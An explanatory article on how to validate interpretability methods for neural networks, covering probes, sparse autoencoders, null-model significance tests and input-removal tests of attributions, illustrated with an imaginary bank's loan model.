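# Validating interpretability methods and using them to oversee neural networks

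## What interpretability methods claim and what would validate them

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and why it produces a particular output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers write the procedure but do not choose the weights, and nobody can tell why the network made a decision just by reading the weights. Researchers have developed methods that produce claims about networks, such as that a part of the input affected the output, that a concept appears at a certain point in the network, or that certain components do a particular job. A false claim can look as convincing as a true one. Validating a method means testing whether its claims are true of the network and, if people want to use the claims to supervise a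 system, whether they help with that.

### From input to output

An imaginary bank trains a network on its past loans. Applicants state their income, debts, rent, employer and repayment history on a form. The bank does not ask for their postcode because a postcode can be a proxy for the wealth or ethnicity of a neighbourhood, and the bank does not want it to affect lending decisions.

The network receives the form as a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. If income is 1.2, debts are 0.5 and rent is 0.9 (on standardised scales), a unit with weights of 0.6, −0.9 and 0.4 computes 0.72 − 0.45 + 0.36 = 0.63. That 0.63 is an activation, a number the network computes internally while processing an input. The next layer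 takes this layer's activations as its input, and the last layer gives a score. The bank lends if the score is high enough.

Large language models work on the same principle but have more parts. In a transformer, the usual design, every word or piece of a word has its own list of activations, and each layer adds to the numbers in that list. Attention components copy information from one position in the text to another, and other components transform the list at each position. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the list at any layer as the initial encoding of the input plus everything the earlier layers have added. This additive structure makes it practical to study one component's contribution at a time.

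A printout of all the loan model's weights would be a complete record of the computation, but it would not explain why the model refused a loan. The weight of 0.4 on rent has no label, and its effect depends on what every later layer does with the 0.63. Training rewards accurate scores, whether or not individual units match ideas that a loan officer would recognise. Researchers often find single units that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have units by using overlapping representations, though Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis about large models rather than an established fact. They also note that two networks can produce identical outputs through very different computations, so the outputs alone can't show the reason for a refusal either.

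### The families of method

Attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed to an output. For a refused applicant, the scores might put most of the weight on rent and a little on debts. Some methods compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input, while others fit a simpler model to the original model's behavior on similar inputs. Both kinds relate the input to the output without describing the steps between them.

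A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. They collect activations for many inputs, label each input with the property (here, the applicant's district), and fit a formula, often a weighted sum, that predicts the label from the activations. Because training requires these labels, a probe can find only properties that researchers have chosen to look for.

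A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model, trained without labels, that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features. A feature is a direction or unit that researchers take to stand for one concept. The SAE is trained to rebuild the original activations *a* as closely as possible while keeping most features at zero. It minimises the average of ‖*a* − *ψ*(*φ*(*a*))‖² + *λ*‖*φ*(*a*)‖₁, where *φ* turns activations into features, *ψ* turns them back, and *λ* sets how strongly training penalises feature activation. A person or a language model then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

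A circuit is a subset of a network's components that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. In the best-known example, a small language model continues a repeated sequence, predicting C after A B C A B. One attention component marks each position with the token before it, so the position of C is marked with B. At the second B, a later component attends to the position with that mark and raises the probability of C.

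The newest family of methods describes activations in words. The simplest version applies the network's final output step to activations from a middle layer and lists the resulting words. More ambitious versions paste the activations into another prompt and let the model continue, or train an activation verbalizer, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. These descriptions are easy to read, but Barez and colleagues report that verbalizers often reconstruct the original input and infer a likely explanation from it, without drawing on anything else in the activations.

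### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computes, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. An explanation can have one without the other. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce sentences that sound like human reasons, but nothing in that training ties the sentences to the network's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, since the judge has no cue to distrust it.

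Researchers usually can't measure the faithfulness of explanations by comparing them with correct ones, because for most networks no correct explanations are available. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply them, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. Asking people which inputs ought to matter does not help either, because their answers describe how the model should decide, and a method also has to explain the model's mistakes. Researchers can build networks whose workings they know in advance and test methods on those, but then they have to argue that the results carry over to networks whose workings nobody designed.

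Researchers can test only indirectly whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning, and every indirect test rests on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature: that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model reasons similarly on similar inputs when its decisions are similar, and that the parts of an input contribute independently. None of these is safe, and the first is directly challenged by the fact that different computations can produce identical outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that strict faithfulness is out of reach, since any explanation shorter than the computation leaves something out and a determined critic can always find a case where the omission matters. They called for assessing degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular tasks and kinds of input. That seems right, but it makes it more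 important to specify what an explanation is supposed to be faithful about.

### Four claims about the loan model

Suppose an auditor suspects that the loan model has picked up postcodes after all. There are four things the auditor might end up claiming, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. **Presence.** The activations contain information about the applicant's postcode.
2. **Use.** The network's score depends on that information.
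3. **Coverage.** The auditor's account of how the network decides, postcode included, fits its decisions across the range of applicants.
4. **Decision value.** A loan officer who knows the account makes better decisions.

The auditor can test for presence with a probe. Suppose the applicants come from ten districts in equal numbers, so guessing is right 10% of the time, and a probe the auditor trained on past applicants correctly predicts the district of new ones 80% of the time. (All figures for the loan model are invented.) That is good evidence of presence, provided the same procedure does much worse on a null model, a network in which there is nothing to find. The result is also unsurprising, since rents and employers differ by district and the form therefore contains traces of the postcode the bank left off.

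Those traces might pass through the network without affecting anything. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that this can easily happen. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained some of them only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations the networks started with. In a separate comparison, probe accuracy was 82.5% for a similar network that started with these representations and 61.4% for one that started with random ones.

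Those were small networks of an older design, but *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports the same gap in a transformer that counts shapes in an image. The experiments used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another to test whether the output changes accordingly. In the final layers, a probe on the image patches that contained shapes could read the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those patches' activations between images left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but swapping their activations could change the answer from one to two. A probe's accuracy, whether high or low, therefore does not establish whether the network uses the information. The evidence comes from one network and 20 pairs of artificial images, so it shows that the mismatch can occur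 but gives little indication of how common it is.

To support a claim that the network uses postcode information, the auditor has to change that information inside the network and see whether the scores move. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing it. If a probe separates one district from the rest along a direction *w* in the activations *h*, the auditor replaces *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w*/‖*w*‖²)*w*, which deletes only what lies along that direction. If refusals turn into approvals, the deleted information was affecting the scores. However, the direction may also carry legitimate information about rent, in which case the auditor has removed more than the postcode. If nothing changes, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Intervening on internal components still gives far better evidence of use than any probe score, and that evidence can be strong if the auditor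 controls for both problems.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains the distinction using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The lowest rung is associations (does A go with B?), the middle rung is interventions (does changing A change B?), and the top rung is counterfactuals (in this case, would changing A have changed B?). A probe score belongs on the lowest rung and the auditor's removal test on the middle one. A refused applicant who asks "would I have got the loan if I lived elsewhere?" is asking a counterfactual question. The auditor can rerun that application with the postcode information edited, but it is hard to decide what to hold fixed. Someone who lived elsewhere would probably pay a different rent, and the answer may depend on whether the rent changes too.

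Researchers often blur these rungs. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as going beyond the evidence, for instance by using "encodes" in a way that suggests the encoded information affects the network's output. They describe the work as a pilot study and attribute the pattern more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. They had to infer each claim's strength from its verbs, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that the confusion is common.

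Suppose the auditor does establish that the network uses postcodes, because deleting the postcode information turns 60 of 1,000 refusals into approvals. It would still be badly misleading to say that this is how the network decides, since the other 940 refusals stand without it. A claim of coverage needs a fuller account and tests in both directions. The auditor removes the components named in the account and checks that the behaviour breaks down, then keeps only those components, sets everything else to neutral values and checks that the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both results with those for random sets of components of the same size. They also advise examining the inputs that the account fails to fit, which can matter more than the overall figure. An account whose components alone reproduce 930 of 1,000 decisions is not a good one if most of the other 70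 applicants are self-employed.

Even an account with full coverage may not be the only correct one. Joshi and colleagues point out that a different set of components may produce the same behaviour equally well, so "a circuit for refusals" is safer than "the circuit". The test results apply only to applicants like those in the sample, so if the bank starts lending to students next year, the auditor will have to run the tests again.

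The claim of decision value is that an account of the model helps people oversee it, which means noticing, understanding, and correcting or stopping its errors. At the bank, the overseer might be a loan officer who reviews refusals and can overturn them. A faithful and complete account could still make no difference to the officer, because it is too long to read in the time available or because it describes the model in general when the officer needs to know about one file. The auditor therefore has to test the claim on officers, by having them review the same cases with and without the account and comparing how often they decide correctly.

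Machine learning researchers seldom collect such evidence. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, surveyed 617 papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a study with users. A language model classified the papers, and its classifications matched the researchers' own in 88% of 25 spot checks. The researchers also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. In this group, 44.1% said the methods had helped significantly, and the same share said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The group is too small for the exact percentages to matter much, but people who cannot check an explanation will have trouble telling whether it helped them.

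A successful trial with loan officers would not validate the other three claims either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight was false as a description of the model. Such a system could help the bank catch individual mistakes, but not find out whether postcodes caused them or repair the model. The officer also needs the authority to overturn a refusal and a standard for what counts as a bad one, and no account of how the network works provides either.

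## Comparing a finding with what an untrained network would give

The loan model's training may account for only part of the 70 points by which the auditor's district probe beat guessing (80% against 10%). A network with random weights also turns different rents and employers into different activations, so a probe trained on those activations might well reach 74%. To find out how much of the 80% comes from training, the auditor has to build untrained networks and run the same method on them.

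In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found spots in its brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists similar results for attribution methods, probes, SAEs and circuit-finding methods, which have all produced plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. The paper proposes a significance test that works for any of these methods.

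### Running the test

1. Choose a statistic *T* that measures how well the explanation fits. For a probe, this can be accuracy on new inputs. For a circuit, it can be how closely the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour.
2. Build *B* null models, which keep the network's architecture but lack the structure that the finding is about.
3. Run the whole method again on each null model and record *T*. For a probe, this means training a new one each time. The old probe would fail on activations unlike those it was trained on, which would make the real result look better than it is.
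4. Compute *p* = (1 + number of null results at least as good as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

Suppose the auditor makes 99 copies of the loan model with fresh random weights and trains a probe on each. Three of these probes score 80% or more, so *p* = (1 + 3) / (99 + 1) = 0.04. If the trained network were drawn from the same distribution as the random ones, *p* would be this low at most 4% of the time.

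Adding 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction counts the real result along with the null results. This keeps *p* above zero and keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the stated level, however many null models the auditor builds. A small *B* only makes the test coarse, because the lowest possible *p* is 1/(*B* + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 null models and 0.0099 for 100. Generating random weights takes little computation, so most of the computation goes into running inputs through the null models and repeating the analysis.

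A small effect can have a low *p*-value. If the typical random copy gives 74%, training accounts for about six of the 70 percentage points between guessing and the probe's result. The auditor should report that figure next to the *p*-value.

One trial of the test used BERT, an early transformer language model, with 100 randomly weighted copies as the null models. In one experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using BERT's activations, averaged over each sentence. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for the random copies. In another experiment, probes identified parts of speech, and only those on BERT's middle layers did better than probes on the random copies. Comparing the probes only with guessing would have greatly overstated what BERT's training contributed.

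### What each null rules out

A low *p* supports different conclusions depending on what the null models lack. The simplest null keeps the network and shuffles the labels. The auditor randomly reassigns the districts among the applicants, retrains the probe and finds that its accuracy on new applicants drops to about 10%. This rules out luck and a probe flexible enough to fit anything as explanations for the original result. It supports the claim that information about the district is present in the network, but it does not show that training contributed to the result, because any network that passes on rents and employers, trained or not, would also beat shuffled labels.

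Comparing a trained network with copies that have random weights tests whether training contributed to a result. If the trained network does better, the input and architecture alone don't explain the result. If it does no better, the information may still be present. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this caveat for parts of speech, because a word's identity reveals a lot about its part of speech and survives a pass through random layers.

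The auditor can also randomise only some of the weights. In the paper's third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The null models kept the learned word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input, and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45, meaning that the probe accounted for 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, this fell to about 0.38. Probes did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones, so the trained layers do add something, but much of the "world map" was already in the embeddings. Null models that also had random embeddings could not have separated the contribution of the embeddings from that of the later layers.

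Partly trained checkpoints are copies of the network saved during training. Suppose an early copy of the loan model has learned which employers are common but still can't tell good loans from bad ones. If the finding is much stronger in the finished model, the auditor can rule out that early, generic learning as its source. If the finding is no stronger in the finished model than in the checkpoint, that is weaker evidence against it than the same result with random weights, because the checkpoint may already contain a partly formed version of the mechanism.

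A probe result that beats all three nulls is still evidence of presence only, not of use.

### Earlier randomisation tests

Researchers made such comparisons well before anyone proposed a common *p*-value for them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested attribution methods that highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. Some maps still looked plausible. A map that traces the outline of a bird will look sensible whether or not the network can recognise birds, so inspecting the map alone doesn't reveal the problem.

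Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, changed the labels rather than the network. In a control task, each word has an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

For the loan model, the auditor could pick a fake district at random for each employer and give it to everyone who works there. This control task would catch a probe that memorises employers, which fully shuffled labels would miss because nothing memorised from them carries over to new applicants. If the probe scores 65% on the fake districts, it can predict many labels just by memorising employers, so its 80% on the real districts is much less impressive.

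### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

An SAE has no labels to shuffle, and people usually judge its features by whether the inputs that activate them seem to share a theme. This check is weak because SAEs also find apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes. One likely reason is the structure of the text. The word "Paris" always enters the network as the same numbers, and a random layer always transforms those numbers in the same way, so an SAE can recover a "Paris" feature from a network that has learned nothing about Paris.

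A researcher who wants to credit such features to training should therefore train SAEs on random copies of the network too, label their features by the same procedure and compare the scores. It is also worth testing whether the SAE's own learning matters, by fixing its feature directions at random values and training only its remaining parts on the intact network. If the resulting features get labels as good as those of a fully trained SAE, good labels are not evidence that the SAE has discovered the network's own units.

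### Testing thousands of features at once

An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, and testing them all creates the same problem that produced the salmon result. Suppose the auditor trains an SAE with 10,000 features on the loan model and tests each one for a link with the applicant's district at the 1% level. Even if no feature has a link, about 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 will pass by chance, and they would look persuasive if the auditor listed them with their top examples. If 150 features pass, as many as 100 or so may be false finds.

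*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a deliberate demonstration in which the researchers passed 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT with random weights. They took the main directions along which each layer's activations varied and correlated each direction with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level without correction for the number of tests, but the researchers did not expect them to survive such a correction.

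The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the auditor's 1% becomes one in a million. Reaching that level would take 999,999 null networks, because 99 can't give a *p* below 0.01. The auditor can make do with 99 by letting *T* be the best score among all 10,000 features. They record the best score from each null network and accept a feature in the real one only if its score beats all 99. Each null network's best score is also chosen from 10,000 features, so if there is nothing to find, the chance of even one false find is at most 1%.

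The same reasoning applies to choices that researchers often don't count as tests. If the auditor looked at 12 layers and reported the best, every null run must also pick the best of 12 layers. Correcting for the number of tests would not fix the problem with the sentiment probes on trained BERT, because their results were far above chance. They looked impressive only because they were compared with guessing, which was the wrong baseline.

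### After the nulls fail

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports experiments on acceptance guards, the tests used to decide whether a proposed finding counts as a discovery. The experiments examine whether a method that rejects every null it is tested on can be trusted when it accepts a finding.

In one experiment, the researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched each feature with the next word that was most over-represented ("enriched") where the feature was active, and accepted the match if the word appeared there more than four times as often as usual. For each layer they also built four nulls, including a random direction and a feature with its coordinates scrambled. All 16 nulls failed the test.

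The researchers then tested whether the 150 most enriched features from each layer did what their labels suggested. On text that they had not used for training or labelling, they subtracted a feature's contribution from the activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next word. If a feature is about "London", removing it should hurt predictions of "London" more than other predictions. They could test 405 of the 600 features this way. Of these, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that had similar activity but different labels. Enrichment was therefore informative, since the enriched features passed about 90 times as often as their controls, but more than half of those tested did not have the effect that their labels implied.

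Some of that shortfall could be due to the removal test being insensitive, so the researchers also tried it on directions they had constructed to affect a chosen word. In the two Pythia-410M layers, removing these directions often had the wrong effect, so the check could not validate the test. In the two Pythia-160M layers, the test detected 90% of the constructed directions, while 40% of the enriched features passed. Insensitivity is unlikely to explain most of the failures there, though a feature with a weak effect is easier to miss than a direction built to have a strong one. A second test, which switched features on where they were normally inactive, gave more support, and 70% of features passed at least one of the two tests. The other 30% had a convincing label but no evidence of a matching effect.

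A separate experiment in the paper shows the problem with weak nulls. The researchers fitted maps from one language model's activations to another's and accepted a map if it reconstructed the second model's activations well or if the two sets of activations were similar overall. Their first three kinds of null all failed this test. They judged those nulls too easy and replaced them with harder ones, such as the fitted map followed by a random rotation, and the same test accepted 12 of 20. The rotation ruined the map but left the similarity score unchanged, because that score is computed from the two sets of activations without using the map. An intervention test rejected all the harder nulls. The researchers chose all the nulls themselves and used models of at most 410 million parameters, so the rates may not carry over to larger models. Researchers who report that a method "beat the null"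 should still specify which null it beat and how the accepted findings did on a different kind of test.

### Are most neurons legible?

Many researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can be understood as they are and that researchers had misread the earlier evidence. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling them its poles. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that roughly 90% of poles had one main function and another 7% had two related ones, while 2–4% remained unexplained.

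Cammarata's best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an early image model with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. He also retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He judged 99–100% of the neurons in the retrained model's last layer to be easily interpretable, whereas he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in that layer of the original. He thinks most of the remaining mixed neurons began with one meaning and extended to a related one. For example, one language neuron started with "iy", then extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy".

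Further evidence followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, so even a vague description might pass. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

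Much of the disagreement is over what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if we go by the texts that activate it, but only one if we go by the word it promotes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of Cammarata's examples still looked like mixtures. Cammarata says that the percentage changes with the thresholds and should be used only as a rough guide.

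Legible neurons might also not be enough to make a network legible. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), in the Hindustan Times, reports that Nanda worries it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, since one that looks harmless could act differently in combination with others. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the LessWrong user inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so anyone trying to explain one output of the largest model would have many more neurons to read, however clear each one was.

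Commentators compared the 90% with the 1.7% that Cammarata's own project at OpenAI had found interpretable in 2023. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *I Can See Everything* (2026) that the two figures weren't like for like. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from 2023. Cammarata went back to it and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports. The sampling error is only about four points either way. But GPT-2 XL had not changed since 2023, so the whole increase came from better tools and a different standard of judgement. Tools that find a main meaning in 70% of neurons might also find one in a large share of things that aren't neurons.

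A suitable null is a set of random directions, each a random mixture of the neurons in one layer. The auditor would collect the texts that activate each direction most strongly, mix them with the texts for real neurons, and apply the same tools and thresholds without knowing which were which. If 90% of neurons had one main job but only 30% of random directions did, that would be strong evidence that neurons are special. If 80% of random directions did, most of the 90% would reflect how readily the audit finds a theme. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis, and Cammarata's figure for Qwen3-32B also has to exceed such a baseline. A comparison with neurons from a randomly weighted copy of the model would instead test whether training made neurons legible. The untrained neurons could score high too, since one that responds to a handful of words may seem to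 have one job.

Another useful check would be to mix the top examples of two unrelated neurons and count how often the audit still reports a single theme, since people looking for a connection between cats and cars will usually find one. The V-shape explanation has stronger support because it also fits images outside the original puzzle. The neuron responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation.

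## Removing parts of the input to test an attribution

An attribution may pass the test of Adebayo and colleagues, by changing when the network's weights are randomised, but still highlight the wrong parts of the input. To check for this, researchers remove the highlighted parts and measure how much the output changes. If an attribution ranks rent as by far the most important input to the loan model's score, changing the rent should change the score more than changing anything else on the form.

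### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the two most popular versions of this test in *RISE*. Deletion starts with the full input and removes its parts in order from the highest attribution to the lowest. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred input and restores the parts in the same order. For both, the researcher plots the output after each step and measures the area under the curve. A good attribution gives a small area for deletion, because the output falls early, and a large one for insertion, because it rises early. Nobody has to mark which parts should matter, so an attribution isn't penalised for correctly showing that a network recognises cows by the grass around them.

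Suppose a classifier gives the review "The soup was truly delicious" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an empty review 0.50. "Delicious" adds 0.30, "truly" adds 0.08, "soup" adds 0.02 and the other words add nothing. An attribution that ranks the words in that order produces the first row of scores below.

| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution's order | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
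| A random order (was, soup, the, delicious, truly) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Each step covers a fifth of the input, and the first and last scores count half. The attribution's deletion area is therefore 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.52 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.25) = 0.564, against 0.788 for the random order. The average over all 120 possible orders is 0.70. Insertion in the attribution's order gives 0.836, and the random average is again 0.70. The comparison with random orders is essential because some classifiers lose confidence quickly whichever words are removed first, so any attribution would get a small deletion area.

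### The effect of the mask

Removing part of an input means replacing it with something else, such as a grey patch, a blur or a gap in the sentence. The rule for making the replacement is called the removal operator. The network's training data contained nothing like the altered input, so the score may fall because of the replacement rather than the missing information.

Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that restoring an oval patch of pixels to a plain canvas could make a classifier predict a balloon. They therefore used a blurred canvas for insertion, which avoids sharp edges. For deletion they used constant values, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

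Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The accuracy of a standard image network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with the same proportion of pixels replaced reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the images was still there.

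The choice of operator also affects which attribution looks best, even for a single unit of the loan model. The unit described earlier multiplies an income of 1.2 by 0.6 and debts of 0.5 by −0.9. Setting income to zero moves the unit's total by 0.72 and setting debts to zero moves it by 0.45, so income matters more. If the auditor instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each input, the noise in income moves the total by 0.30 on average and the noise in debts moves it by 0.45, so debts matter more.

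*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved that linear models have this problem in general. The best deletion scores go to methods that in effect multiply each input by the output's sensitivity to it when the operator is zeros, and to methods that use the sensitivity alone when it is uniform noise. In experiments on an image network, the deletion ranking of more than 15 attribution methods depended heavily on the operator. Insertion rankings were steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, so these rankings may reflect which methods restore a normal-looking image soonest. No existing operator in the tests both removed the information and kept the images close to normal ones, though a replacement image built for the particular network did better on this trade-off.

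### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to eliminate the effect of the mask by training new networks on masked images. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), ranks the pixels of every training and test image by attribution, replaces the top 10%, 30% or more with the average colour, and trains a network from scratch on the altered images. A better attribution should make the new network's accuracy fall further.

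They first tried it on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when they removed the uninformative inputs first. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall much until they started removing the informative ones.

On three photograph datasets, three widely used methods did worse than a random ordering at every level of removal: plain gradients (the output's sensitivity to each pixel), integrated gradients (which add up the sensitivities along a path from a blank image to the real one) and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient). They also did no better than an edge detector that doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

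The procedure takes a lot of compute. The experiments used 540 modified datasets with five training runs on each, or 2,700 runs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) restricted the test to CIFAR10, a dataset of tiny images, because of the compute required.

A more fundamental problem is that retraining produces a different network from the one whose decisions need explaining. Suppose the loan model relies on rent and ignores the employer, although both carry much the same information. If the auditor removes rent and retrains, the new network can use the employer instead, and its accuracy may hardly change. A correct attribution to rent would then look wrong. Retraining mainly tests whether the removed inputs held information that the remaining inputs lack. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when inputs are redundant,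 accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

Retraining also gives an advantage to blurry attributions. In the CIFAR10 experiment, smoothing one method's maps raised its score to match the leading methods, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind. This is probably because a network can reconstruct scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but not a whole missing object. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, which may explain part of their success.

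### Adversarial replacement

*AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) keeps the original network and replaces each removed part of the input with the same part of an adversarial copy. The method makes this copy by altering the input's values in ten small steps, each in a direction that increases the network's error. It limits the size of the changes so that the full copy brings accuracy down to about chance. Because the changes are small, the replacement doesn't introduce a grey patch or silence that could itself affect the network's output.

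One way to test an attribution is to remove the most relevant parts of the input first, repeat the test with the least relevant parts first, and measure the gap between the two accuracy curves. A random attribution should produce no gap. In tests on brain recordings (EEG) divided into time windows, random attributions had an average gap of 0.126 when the removed windows were replaced with zeros and 0.003 when they were replaced with adversarial values.

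On images, replacing the removed parts with zeros produced almost no gap for random attributions. But when judged only by removing the most relevant parts first, Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights regions using a late layer's activations, did no better than chance. The average fall was 0.762 of the maximum for Grad-CAM and 0.763 for random attributions. With adversarial values, the figures were 0.724 and 0.527.

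A reliable replacement operator should also produce similar rankings of attribution methods whether the features rated most important or least important are removed first. Adversarial replacement gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, network and input type, compared with 10 for interpolation from neighbouring values and eight for zeros. However, interpolation was more consistent on all three ImageNet networks. With zeros, the two rankings were negatively correlated in six of the nine image combinations, so methods that ranked high in one tended to rank low in the other.

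The method requires access to the network's gradients and an attack on every input. It may also introduce its own confound, because an attack exploits whatever the network is most sensitive to, which may not be what the network relies on for ordinary inputs, and because several attribution methods use the same gradients as the attack. Hsieh and colleagues did not test language models.

### Comparing operators on language models

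Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, accept that every operator has some bias and compare two. They keep the 20% of tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest attributions and remove the rest, either by deleting them or by putting in text from other examples after filtering out words that give away the label. They then calculate how much of the original score survives:

retention = (score with kept tokens − score with empty input) / (score with full input − score with empty input)

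For the soup review, 20% is one word. Keeping "delicious" gives (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75. They repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size under the same operator and report the win rate, the percentage of random sets that the attribution beats. Any damage the operator does to all inputs affects the scores of both the attribution and the random sets.

The experiments covered two attribution methods, one based on attention and one on gradients, across seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks. The largest difference between deleting text and replacing it came from Llama-3.2 on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, a gap of 44 percentage points. That case was an outlier, since the median gap for attention on the three short-text tasks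 was 1.7 points. Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on short texts, but replacement gave the higher one for most models on long film reviews.

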